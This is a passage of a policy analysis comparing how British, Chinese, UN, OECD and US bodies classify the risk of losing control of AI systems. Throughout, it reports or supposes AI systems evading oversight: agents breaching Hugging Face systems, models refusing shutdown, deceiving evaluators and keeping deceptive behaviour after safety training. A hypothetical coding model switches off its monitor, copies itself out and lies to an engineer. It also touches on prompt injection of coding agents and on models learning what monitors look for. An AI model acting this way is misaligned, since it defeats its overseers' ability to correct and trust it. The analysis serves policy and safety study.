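Britain changed its vocabulary but did not drop the subject. The government launched the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate quotes the official reason for the new name, which was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The government's announcement gave examples that all involve people using AI to cause harm, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.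 It ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute's work covered more than the announcement did. According to the House of Lords Library, its tasks include testing for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and two of its teams deal with the problem directly. The control team designs and tests procedures meant to stop AI systems from undermining human control. In one, an AI monitor flags suspicious actions and a person audits them. The alignment team funds research into training methods that reward the behaviour people want. It looks especially for methods that need little human supervision, because people cannot check everything that large numbers of capable systems do.

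The January 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has no entry for loss of control of an AI system. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, and did not score it. The public register is a shortened version of a classified assessment, so the classified document may contain more.

Loss of control would be hard to score in any case. The register describes a reasonable worst case for each acute risk and estimates its likelihood. Officials assess malicious risks over the next two years, considering the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. For accidents and natural hazards, they look five years ahead and rely more on past frequency and scientific models. A misaligned AI system may have no attacker behind it whose intent analysts could assess, and there have been too few serious incidents to estimate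 a frequency.

### MI5's two speeches

In October 2025, Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China before turning to AI as "one last risk". He started with misuse by terrorists, who were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and by states, which were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks. He then described a "next frontier", the possible danger that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control".

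That wording closely matches the UN panel's later definition, but McCallum classified the risk as a future one. He ruled out "Hollywood movie scenarios" and said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", though it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He said MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about the risk, but described no operation or policy to address it. A Conservative peer responded by submitting a question in the House of Lords, which led to the January 2026 debate.

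McCallum's speech of 13 October 2026 came three months after the July breach. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he distinguished misuse by "human adversaries" from risks "posed by AI itself", which he identified with the alignment problem. He said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". He had placed these risks in the future in 2025 and still called them potential in 2026, but said MI5 was now giving the question serious attention. NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, a Reuters summary, lists AI among the main threats in the speech, alongside Iran, Russia and terrorism.

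McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will be part of MI5 and work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends against cyberattacks. LBC describes its job as assessing the potential risks of developing AI, which is broad enough to include misalignment. Misuse may still take priority, since the centre's two partners mostly deal with human criminals and hackers. Among misuses, McCallum gave the most weight to AI that helps create biological weapons.

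### The prime minister's statement of November 2026

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further on 30 November 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on countries to rally behind one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He proposed four guardrails for international agreement:

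- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail covers only control, and the fourth covers misuse among other things. This is similar to the 2023 British paper, which had separate headings for loss of control and misuse.

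Burnham's evidence came from the AI Security Institute, which published a letter to him that day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The Associated Press reports that Burnham told a parliamentary committee the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. His own claim that the world is at a "tipping point" is firmer than the institute's view.

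The same statement's measures on cybersecurity are much more concrete than those on control. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The government planned to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The bill requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increases the fines for cutting corners. On control, Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The institute would publish proposed international standards for discussion, and Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its year leading the G20 group of large economies.

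The difference matters for an incident like the July breach. If AI agents broke into a British data centre, the 24-hour duty might apply because the break-in would be an attack. If a developer lost control of an agent that did not break into anyone else's systems, the government's description of the bill does not suggest that anyone would have to report it.

### The UN panel's report and brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put loss of control in a chapter on security in its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, before the July breach. The report discusses control in several places, and the problem is slightly different in each.

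| Part of the report | What the panel found | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking | A gap between capabilities and risk management that could end in catastrophe |
| Section 3.4, on security, systems and the environment | Loss of control is a prominent alignment risk, alongside bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | A security risk |
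| Section 3.7, on management, governance and reliability | Nobody has turned human oversight into a requirement that people can measure | A weakness in governance |
| A box on open-source AI | Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released it | Misuse by whoever downloads it |

Section 3.4 cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for its account of alignment. That edition puts loss of control under malfunctions, so the panel relied on the same science but classified the risk differently. The panel's idea of security is broad. The section begins with cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems themselves, then covers alignment, fake media, energy and water use, electronic waste, and the exposure of poorer countries that depend on foreign software.

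The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI groups alignment with security because it finds that alignment failures and security vulnerabilities "interact and compound". Its report does not explain in detail how they do so, but coding agents offer an example. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads while it works. The panel reports that researchers have documented success rates of up to 84 per cent for attacks on widely used coding agents. To its operator, an agent that obeys hidden instructions may look just like one that has developed a goal of its own. The operator has to stop the agent before knowing which it is, and would probably do so in the same way.

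The panel's evidence on hacking also bears on control. The panel reports that one frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. On a test that asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. The panel presents this as a dual-use problem, since attackers and defenders want the same ability. But a model that finds flaws in other people's software may also find them in the software that confines it, and ten days after the report came out, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

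Section 3.7 treats control as something for managers and regulators to measure. Evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, because testing the model alone can miss the danger. Testing agents one at a time cannot detect risks that arise when several interact. These findings would apply equally to a hospital's scheduling software, and none requires a security agency.

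The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also limits what it can mean by security. The panel quotes the General Assembly resolution that created it, which restricts its work to "the non-military domain". It therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the malicious military use of chemical and biological technology. MI5 uses security to mean defending one country against threats, while the panel's meaning is closer to protecting systems that many countries share.

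The September 2026 brief on the July breach makes that idea more explicit by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. In UN usage, collective security means that states treat a threat to one as a threat to all. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The brief therefore reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with shared dangers, and presents their approaches as options without recommending any.

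The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It also warns that stopping the agents in July does not show that people could control more capable ones. Its placement of loss of control is therefore tentative. It describes where the subject may be moving, and the panel published the brief as an unedited advance version that may still change.

### What security agencies could contribute

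Treating loss of control as a security matter gives the job to bodies that already exist. Security agencies have vetted staff, legal powers to obtain information, and people on duty at night. A new regulator takes years to set up. In Britain, for example, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the House of Lords Library found that the government had still not published such a bill by January 2026. Over the same period, the AI Security Institute tested models without a statute of its own. The United States also moved quickly with its 2023 order because it could use an existing law.

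Security agencies can also keep secrets, so a company may be more willing to tell them about a dangerous weakness in its model. Secrecy has another benefit specific to loss of control. If developers publish exactly how they monitor a model, the description may end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what the monitor looks for.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the work. McCallum acknowledged the general problem in 2025, when he said the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 and accepted that a secret agency has an extra duty to be accurate in what it submits to judges, because the public cannot see most of what it does. A classified finding that a model is under control would deserve similar caution.

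Monitoring is probably the most practical contribution. An agent that copies itself to an outside server or steals a password leaves traces much like those of a human intruder. Network defenders already look for such traces, and they don't need to know whether a person left them. An agency that receives reports from many companies might also notice patterns that no single company could see, which would help fill the gap the UN panel identified.

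The remaining part of the case for treating loss of control as a security matter is emergency response. The British government commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to study preparations for a loss-of-control incident. According to the House of Lords Library's summary of the July 2025 report, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers write escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommended that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has proposed that countries set up matching "off switches" so that they could quickly shut down a system that had escaped. Governments negotiate that kind of agreement through their security and diplomatic services. But developers would have to carry out most of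 RAND's advice, since they are the ones who can see the model and shut it down, so a security agency could coordinate the response but could rarely conduct it alone.

### Whether security bodies need an adversary

Security bodies are used to looking for an enemy. McCallum described MI5's history as more than a century of out-innovating human adversaries. Analysts commonly judge a threat by whether someone has both the capability and the intent to cause harm. A misaligned AI system may have the capability, but its "intent" is a by-product of training, and there may be no hostile government or group behind it.

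Official assessments of AI and hacking tend to picture a skilled attacker using AI as a tool. An NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely and that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". It describes the threat as people working together with machines. The July 2026 breach does not quite refute the forecast, because OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks, but it fits that picture badly.

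Looking for an enemy could delay the response to an escaped AI agent. Investigators who find an intrusion naturally ask who is behind it, as the British authorities were still doing a week after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If the intruder is an escaped agent, they urgently need to know which company was running it, since that company can switch it off. The same habit may also lead agencies to guard against outsiders, although in a loss of control the danger comes from inside the company. Security agencies usually see a leading AI company as something to defend against foreign spies, and most of the information that the 2023 order required served that purpose.

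Defenders of the security placement can answer that treating a model as an adversary is useful even if the model means no harm. The procedures of the AI Security Institute's control team are meant to hold even if the model tries to defeat them, so nobody has to decide first whether it would. Banks similarly require two signatures on a large payment without believing that any particular clerk is a thief. The EU's Code of Practice also counts AI models among possible insider threats. McCallum's remark that AI may never "mean" harm suggests that MI5's leadership, at least, does not require hostile intent before taking the risk seriously.

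Another reply is that national security covers much more than spies and terrorists. Governments also plan for pandemics, floods and nuclear accidents, which need no enemy, and the British risk register lists such hazards alongside deliberate attacks. This is a good answer for governments that give the work to emergency planners, but a weaker one for Britain, which has put its new assessment centre inside MI5, an intelligence service. MI5 said it was already running near-record numbers of terrorism investigations in 2025. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that a year later McCallum described a fourfold rise in threats from hostile states. Staff with that workload may well leave a hypothetical accident until last.

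The adversary can also be another country. A government that sees AI as part of a contest with a rival may decide that losing the race is the greater security risk and accept weaker controls. The Associated Press contrasts Burnham's statement with Trump's priority of beating China in AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead argues that quick international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries. Two governments could both call loss of control a security matter and draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow down.

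None of these responses helps with passive loss of control, which involves no network intruder and no emergency to declare. Britain deals with it in guidance that the government issued to ordinary regulators in February 2024. The guidance, quoted by the House of Lords Library, calls it "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system's operations, however safe or autonomous the system is. The guidance has no statutory force, and each regulator applies it only within its own sector.

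## Described as a future risk: China's frameworks and the OECD

MI5's director general called loss of control a future danger in a speech about national security. China's main official document on AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, lists "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", the only one of its 26 risks whose heading refers to the future. The OECD and the UK's Government Office for Science have also described loss of control as a future possibility, but in documents that are entirely about the future.

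### Who writes the Chinese framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) sets China's cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. It released the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024. The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) organised AI institutes, research bodies and companies to draft the second version, released a year later. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the second version a "technical document" of the committee. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Alibaba and Huawei are among the organisations thanked in the document.

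Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, compare the voluntary framework with NIST's guidance but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

Sheehan and Singer also ask whom the framework is for, since a warning written mainly for foreign diplomats would reveal less about Chinese thinking. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the first is presented as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme. But the regulator launched the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first had already led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is Chinese. If so, the clause on control probably reflects what Chinese officials and their advisers believe.

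### One word for safety and security

The framework's Chinese title uses the word *anquan* (安全), which covers protection from both accidents and attack, so English translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time. The committee's own English text of the first version uses "safety" in the title, "equal emphasis on development and security" in a principle, and "safety and security incidents" in a passage on emergencies.

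Chinese has longer phrases for national security or the safety of machinery, so officials can distinguish safety from security when they need to. But they can use the headline word without deciding whether loss of control is an accident or a threat, a question on which the International AI Safety Report and Biden's executive order differ. The word's breadth also helps explain why a cybersecurity committee writes about false information, jobs and the social order in a single document. The committee instead sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself or in its use.

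The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is no more exact. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary therefore starts from ordinary usage, which has two dimensions. The first is that a thing stops working according to its rules or to what people want. The second is that people lose the ability to operate and manage it, which could include passive loss of control.

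### The first version, September 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) divides risks into two categories. *Inherent* risks come from the technology, such as opaque reasoning, poisoned training data and software flaws. *Application* risks come from its use, and the committee groups them as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The entry on AI becoming uncontrollable is the last of the three ethical risks. The other two are discrimination, along with a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, and upheaval in the traditional social order, for example in how people view work, having children and education. (Geopolitechs credits the first version with a third category that contains AI beyond human control, but the text has only two.)

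In the clause, the committee describes a risk that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Evaluators can test whether a model copies itself or obtains computing power that nobody gave it, but no agreed test exists for self-awareness. None of the three main official definitions of loss of control requires self-awareness, and a system can evade its operators without it. The committee does not explain whether all of these developments must occur before the risk counts as real.

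A table at the end of the document matches each risk with countermeasures. It lists only one for uncontrollable AI, which is also one of the two for upheaval in the social order. This measure calls for AI systems in government departments, critical information infrastructure and fields that affect public safety or health to have efficient "emergency management and control measures". A hospital that could quickly shut down its diagnostic software would meet that recommendation. A laboratory whose unreleased model copied itself to an outside server would probably be outside the listed sectors, although the clause on uncontrollable AI describes that behaviour.

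TC260's advice on everyday control is better developed, appears under other headings, and applies to existing AI. TC260 advises organisations in key sectors to keep AI "subject to human control", avoid relying on it completely, record the cases in which staff overrule it, and be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. These records are a practical check on passive loss of control, because a fall in the number of cases may mean that staff have stopped questioning the system. TC260 also advises developers to test models in sandboxes and to be able to restore earlier versions of commercial products.

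The phrase "loss of control" also appears under real-world risks, where it means that a system in finance, energy, telecommunications or transport fails because of improper use or an outside attack. The first version thus covers loss of control as both a present-day breakdown and a future struggle for power, but labels only the struggle for power "future".

### The second version, September 2025

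The clause kept its future tense. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state-run China Daily, translates it as saying that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will one day make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected. AI might then go through the same steps as in the first version, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control". Some of the difference in wording may be due to translation, since the English of the first version is the committee's own. The sudden leap is new, though, and gives the clause a trigger it previously lacked.

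The table sets the two versions side by side.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Heading above the clause | Ethical risks, within application risks | Derivative risks from AI applications |
| What starts the process | Fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence |
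| Steps | Acquiring outside resources, self-replication, self-awareness, seeking power | The same |
| End point | AI attempts to seize control | AI vies with people for control |
| Neighbouring risks | Discrimination; upheaval in the social order | Lost jobs; strain on electricity, land and water; emotional dependence; upheaval in the social order |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
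| Principle on control | None | Trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Risk grading | The idea only | Five grades |

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new derivative category covers the wider effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment. The category is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls systemic risks. Lost jobs and power shortages fit it well because they grow with the number of people using AI, but a sudden leap in intelligence fits badly because it could happen in one model at one company before the public had used it.

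The second version also adds a principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described it in a commentary for the regulator as a shift from only preventing risks to ensuring that the technology stays under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it must guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Both men were explaining the document on the government's behalf or in its support, so their views are not independent assessments. But a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, which supports their reading. Sheehan and Singer quote its recommendation of a control system at "critical stages", so that people keep "the final decision-making authority".

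Circuit breakers and one-click control address the danger in the clause more directly than the first version's emergency measures did. They stop a system when something goes badly wrong, wherever it is running, as long as its operator can still reach it. That condition is a particular problem for China, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and cannot switch off other people's copies. The second version warns that defects in open models can spread to everything built on them, but Sheehan and Singer find its response unsatisfying because it only calls for more assessment of how those defects spread.

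The phrase "loss of control" gained a third meaning in 2025. Jiang reports a new entry on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain from a model. This is a misuse risk, and it appears in a different part of the framework from the clause on AI vying for control. A reader searching the document for the phrase could easily mistake the weapons entry for a warning about runaway AI.

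The second version grades risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, depending on what the AI system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The scheme is sensible for a bank's chatbot or a city's traffic system. But if a company trained a highly capable model and used it only in its own laboratory, where it began to evade monitoring, the model's intelligence would point to a high grade and its small scale of use to a low one. The accounts by SESEC and by Sheehan and Singer don't describe a rule that lets one criterion override the others. The clause on sudden leaps is about intelligence, so a grader who averaged the three criteria might underrate the kind of case the clause describes.

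### Later Chinese documents

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, two months after the July breach. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which carries the regulator's notice, it still classifies risks, matches them with technical responses and then adds governance measures, but it updates the categories. Its guiding principles include ensuring that AI is safe and controllable. The notice names TC260 as the lead drafter, a role CNCERT/CC had in 2025.

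The largest structural change is that AI agents and robots now have their own entries among the application risks, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary. The framework also analyses real cases, including models that deceived evaluators and refused commands to shut down. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of law who has explained the drafting, attributes the change to the way an agent's actions in cyberspace now carry over into the physical world.

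An appendix on agents recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk operations, and withdraw an agent's credentials and clear up leftover processes when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*, an Azerbaijani report in Russian, adds that the risks covered include excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked credentials. Several of these risks match the failures the UN panel found behind the July breach, especially in the handling of credentials.

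Neither Xinhua's notice nor the OhmyNews commentary mentions a new heading for the old clause on AI vying with people for control. Most likely, that extreme scenario is still classed as a future risk, while agents that exceed their permissions are now classed as a present one. That would be a partial change of placement. The first version also separated present breakdowns from a future struggle, but gave much less detail on the present risks.

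Other Chinese documents since 2025 have not changed the placement. According to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, a revision of the cybersecurity law added AI provisions but created no binding duties for AI developers. The newsletter's September 2026 headlines report that the regulator had flagged loss of control a few days before version 3.0 came out. Its October headlines mention export controls, talks with the United States and draft AI laws written by experts, but no further change to the framework.

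The government's public statements have become more urgent than the clause. The day after version 3.0 appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He was responding to warnings from American researchers, so part of his purpose was diplomatic.

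### The OECD's ten priority risks

The OECD's November 2024 report, *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, draws on its Expert Group on AI Futures, whose members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Stuart Russell, who said after the July breach that losses of control were already happening, co-chaired the group with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. Based on the group's judgements, the report narrows a longer list to ten priority risks, which it presents alongside ten benefits and ten policy priorities.

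The priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems, invasive surveillance and growing inequality. None of the ten headings mentions loss of control. The closest covers unexpected harm from inadequate methods for aligning AI systems' objectives with people's preferences and values.

Poor alignment can lead to a loss of control, but it can also do harm without one. A misaligned shopping assistant that steers customers towards expensive products is harmful even if its owner can switch it off. The OECD list covers other routes to losing control in separate entries, one on races between developers that leave too little investment in safety and another on governance that cannot keep up with the technology. The OECD's position on loss of control is therefore spread across at least three entries.

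The OECD ranking reflects what a panel of experts thought deserved policymakers' attention and should not be read as an estimate of probability. The report uses "future" to describe the whole exercise, so the word does not distinguish alignment from the other risks on its list, which include cyberattacks and disinformation, both already happening in 2024. The first version of China's framework uses the word to single out one risk as a forecast.

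### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023 to accompany the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. The Office wrote five scenarios for 2030, whereas the discussion paper sorted risks under headings. The scenarios differ in how capable AI has become, who owns and can use it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

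In one scenario, powerful but unpredictable open-source models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In another, AI spreads quickly through the economy, and one system may be so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use. In a third, authorities struggle to keep up with the number of moderately capable systems, some of them in the hands of authoritarian states and criminals. In the fourth, the public turns against AI over lost jobs, and in the fifth, AI disappoints its investors.

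With this method, officials can ask about control in each future, and the answers differ. In the disappointing future, the problem hardly arises. In the one with a system too general to evaluate, officials may not know whether they still have control, because the tests do not cover enough of what the system does. The scenarios also make their assumptions explicit. China's second version mentions an unexpected leap in intelligence in half a sentence, while the British paper treats the level of capability as one of five things that can vary.

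The Office considered existential risk separately. It found too little evidence to rule out such a threat from highly capable AI systems that are misaligned or poorly controlled, though many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. To pose this threat, an AI would need to gain control of vital systems, such as weapons or finance, and avoid being switched off.

Nobody has to prepare for all five scenarios, which is a practical weakness. The Office did not present them as predictions, so a department that preferred the disappointing future could plan only for that one.

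### The case for the label

TC260's September 2024 framework lists both phishing emails and AI seizing power as risks. Phishing already had victims by then, but no AI had seized power. By calling the second risk a future one, TC260 shows readers that the two rest on different evidence without leaving either out. Describing both in the same tense would have overstated the risk of AI seizing power or made phishing sound hypothetical.

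The first version of China's framework could have omitted the risk, as NIST omitted speculative risks from its generative AI profile. A committee that needs ministries, companies and universities to agree may find that "cannot be excluded" is the strongest wording a sceptical member will accept. That wording commits the signatories to very little, but later editions can build on it. The second version's principle on preventing loss of control would have been harder to justify if the first had not mentioned the risk.

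### Whether the label postpones duties

Critics can reply that institutions deal with present problems first, so calling a risk "future" encourages them to postpone it. Some evidence from China supports this. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could bring a loss of control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. A more careful ranking would also have weighed how long countermeasures take to develop, since a risk ten years away deserves early attention if the defence takes ten years to build.

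China's second version is a useful test of the objection because it kept the label and still recommended preparations. In twelve months the committee added a principle, an appendix that begins with human control, and shutdown mechanisms for extreme situations. It also made a system's intelligence one of the three criteria for grading risk.

But the framework is only advice, so the test shows only that the label did not delay advice. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI regulations so far, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs in a supporting role. Privacy was secondary even though it is not described as a future risk, so the party's priorities explain the absence of binding rules on runaway AI better than the label does. Sheehan and Singer also suggest why those priorities might change, since an AI system that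 escaped human control would also be outside the party's control.

The objection is more convincing when it concerns how officials would decide that a future risk has become a present one. Neither Chinese clause specifies what evidence would justify that change. By 2026, some of the steps listed in the clauses had already happened in a limited form, in laboratory tests of self-copying and in the July breach. Regulators may never be able to confirm self-awareness, so an official who waited for the whole list would have no clear point at which to act.

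The EU's Code handles this through risk tiers that each provider defines in advance. China's framework has no equivalent trigger for the clause, but the committee has published a new version every September since 2024. Version 3.0 has a separate entry for agents and includes cases of models refusing to shut down, which suggests that yearly revisions can partly serve the same purpose. They can do so only after evidence appears and the committee judges it strong enough.

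## Left out: NIST's generative AI profile and the later summit statements

In July 2024, the US standards institute NIST published a list of twelve risks from generative AI that leaves out speculative risks and has no entry for loss of control. Six weeks later, China's standards committee published a framework that lists AI seizing control as a future risk. The statements from the Paris and New Delhi summits do not name loss of control, although governments had named it at Bletchley and Seoul.

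### The twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a "profile", which applies NIST's general framework of January 2023 to one technology. Biden's 2023 executive order told NIST to write it. The twelve risks are:

1. *CBRN information or capabilities*: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. *Confabulation*: false content that a system states with confidence.
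3. *Dangerous, violent or hateful content*.
4. *Data privacy*.
5. *Environmental impacts*.
6. *Harmful bias or homogenisation*: discrimination, and output that is too uniform.
7. *Human-AI configuration*: people who trust a system too much or too little, or grow attached to it.
8. *Information integrity*: misinformation and disinformation.
9. *Information security*: easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
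10. *Intellectual property*.
11. *Obscene, degrading or abusive content*.
12. *Value chain and component integration*: parts from other suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace.

NIST follows the list with more than 200 suggested actions and tags each one with the risks it addresses.

### The rule about evidence

NIST limited the profile to "risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It did not consider, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". It said later updates might add more risks.

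The rule does not mention loss of control, so applying it to that risk is an inference, though a strong one. In a footnote, NIST suggested that organisations could regroup the twelve risks under malfunction, misuse and systemic effects, a scheme it took partly from the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. That edition lists loss of control under malfunctions, so NIST's staff had access to that entry when they borrowed the headings. Another footnote quotes the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the part about dangerous abilities, which includes evading human control.

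NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its section on CBRN weapons opens with "In the future" and reports research in which language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. NIST kept the risk on the list even though it conceded that existing tools lacked some of the abilities it described. An "evidence base" therefore seems to mean that researchers have studied a risk, whatever they found. On that reading, loss of control would have had a fair claim to inclusion, since NIST had cited a relevant experiment three months earlier.

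### What the April draft contained

The experiment appears in the draft that NIST released for comment in April 2024. Researchers had taught a model to give deceptive answers, and it kept doing so after they applied standard safety techniques to correct it. NIST described this under human-AI configuration, which at the time had a much wider definition that included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems".

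The draft also covered something close to passive loss of control. NIST warned that organisations that reorganise around generative AI may lose track of which decisions a system has made, and that their institutional checks may weaken as a result.

By July, NIST had removed all of this from the entry, leaving problems in how individual people relate to a system, such as over-reliance and emotional attachment. The matching passage of the draft lacks the sentence about an evidence base, so NIST seems to have added the rule and narrowed the entry in the same revision. One plausibly led to the other, but NIST did not explain the change. The draft had also asked readers whether to sort the risks into categories, and the staff may have decided that deception by a model did not belong with emotional attachment to a model.

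### One runaway model under the twelve headings

In the earlier example, a company's coding model switches off its monitoring software and copies itself to an outside server. Suppose it also tells an engineer that the monitor crashed. The profile would cover some parts of this episode much better than others.

| What happens | Nearest heading | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers had stopped checking the model's work | Human-AI configuration | Well, as over-reliance |
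| The model copies its weights to an outside server | Information security | Partly, since the entry covers stolen weights but pictures an attacker |
| The model gives a false account of what it did | Confabulation | On the surface, since the entry covers false content but blames the way models predict text |
| The company bought the model and cannot trace the fault | Value chain | Well |
| The model switches off its monitor | None | No entry covers a model that acts against its operator |

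The partial fits could mislead the company. If it classifies the false account as confabulation, it will probably respond with fact-checking, which does nothing about a model that hides its actions. If it classifies the copying as an ordinary security incident, it will look for an intruder. NIST's optional regrouping makes this second mistake more likely, because it puts information security under misuse by humans.

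Some of the profile's advice would help with loss of control. NIST recommends protocols for deactivating a system, criteria for deciding when to do so, and a plan for halting development if the risk becomes unacceptable. It also lists "autonomous agents" among the security threats that organisations should assess. But NIST assumes that the off switch works, and never suggests testing whether a model would interfere with it. One action for developers of highly capable models comes close, because it proposes regular tests of whether "the model may misuse" weapons knowledge or hacking abilities. Read literally, this means misuse by the model itself, but NIST tagged the action for CBRN and information security, so it more likely had human users in mind.

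### What NIST has published since

NIST had not revised the list by mid-2026, when its web page for the whole programme, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still gave July 2024 as the profile's date. According to the page, NIST was revising the underlying framework and planned a profile for critical infrastructure such as power and water.

NIST has covered agents in separate documents, one of which defines the event that the profile left out. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls,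 or security measures" that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

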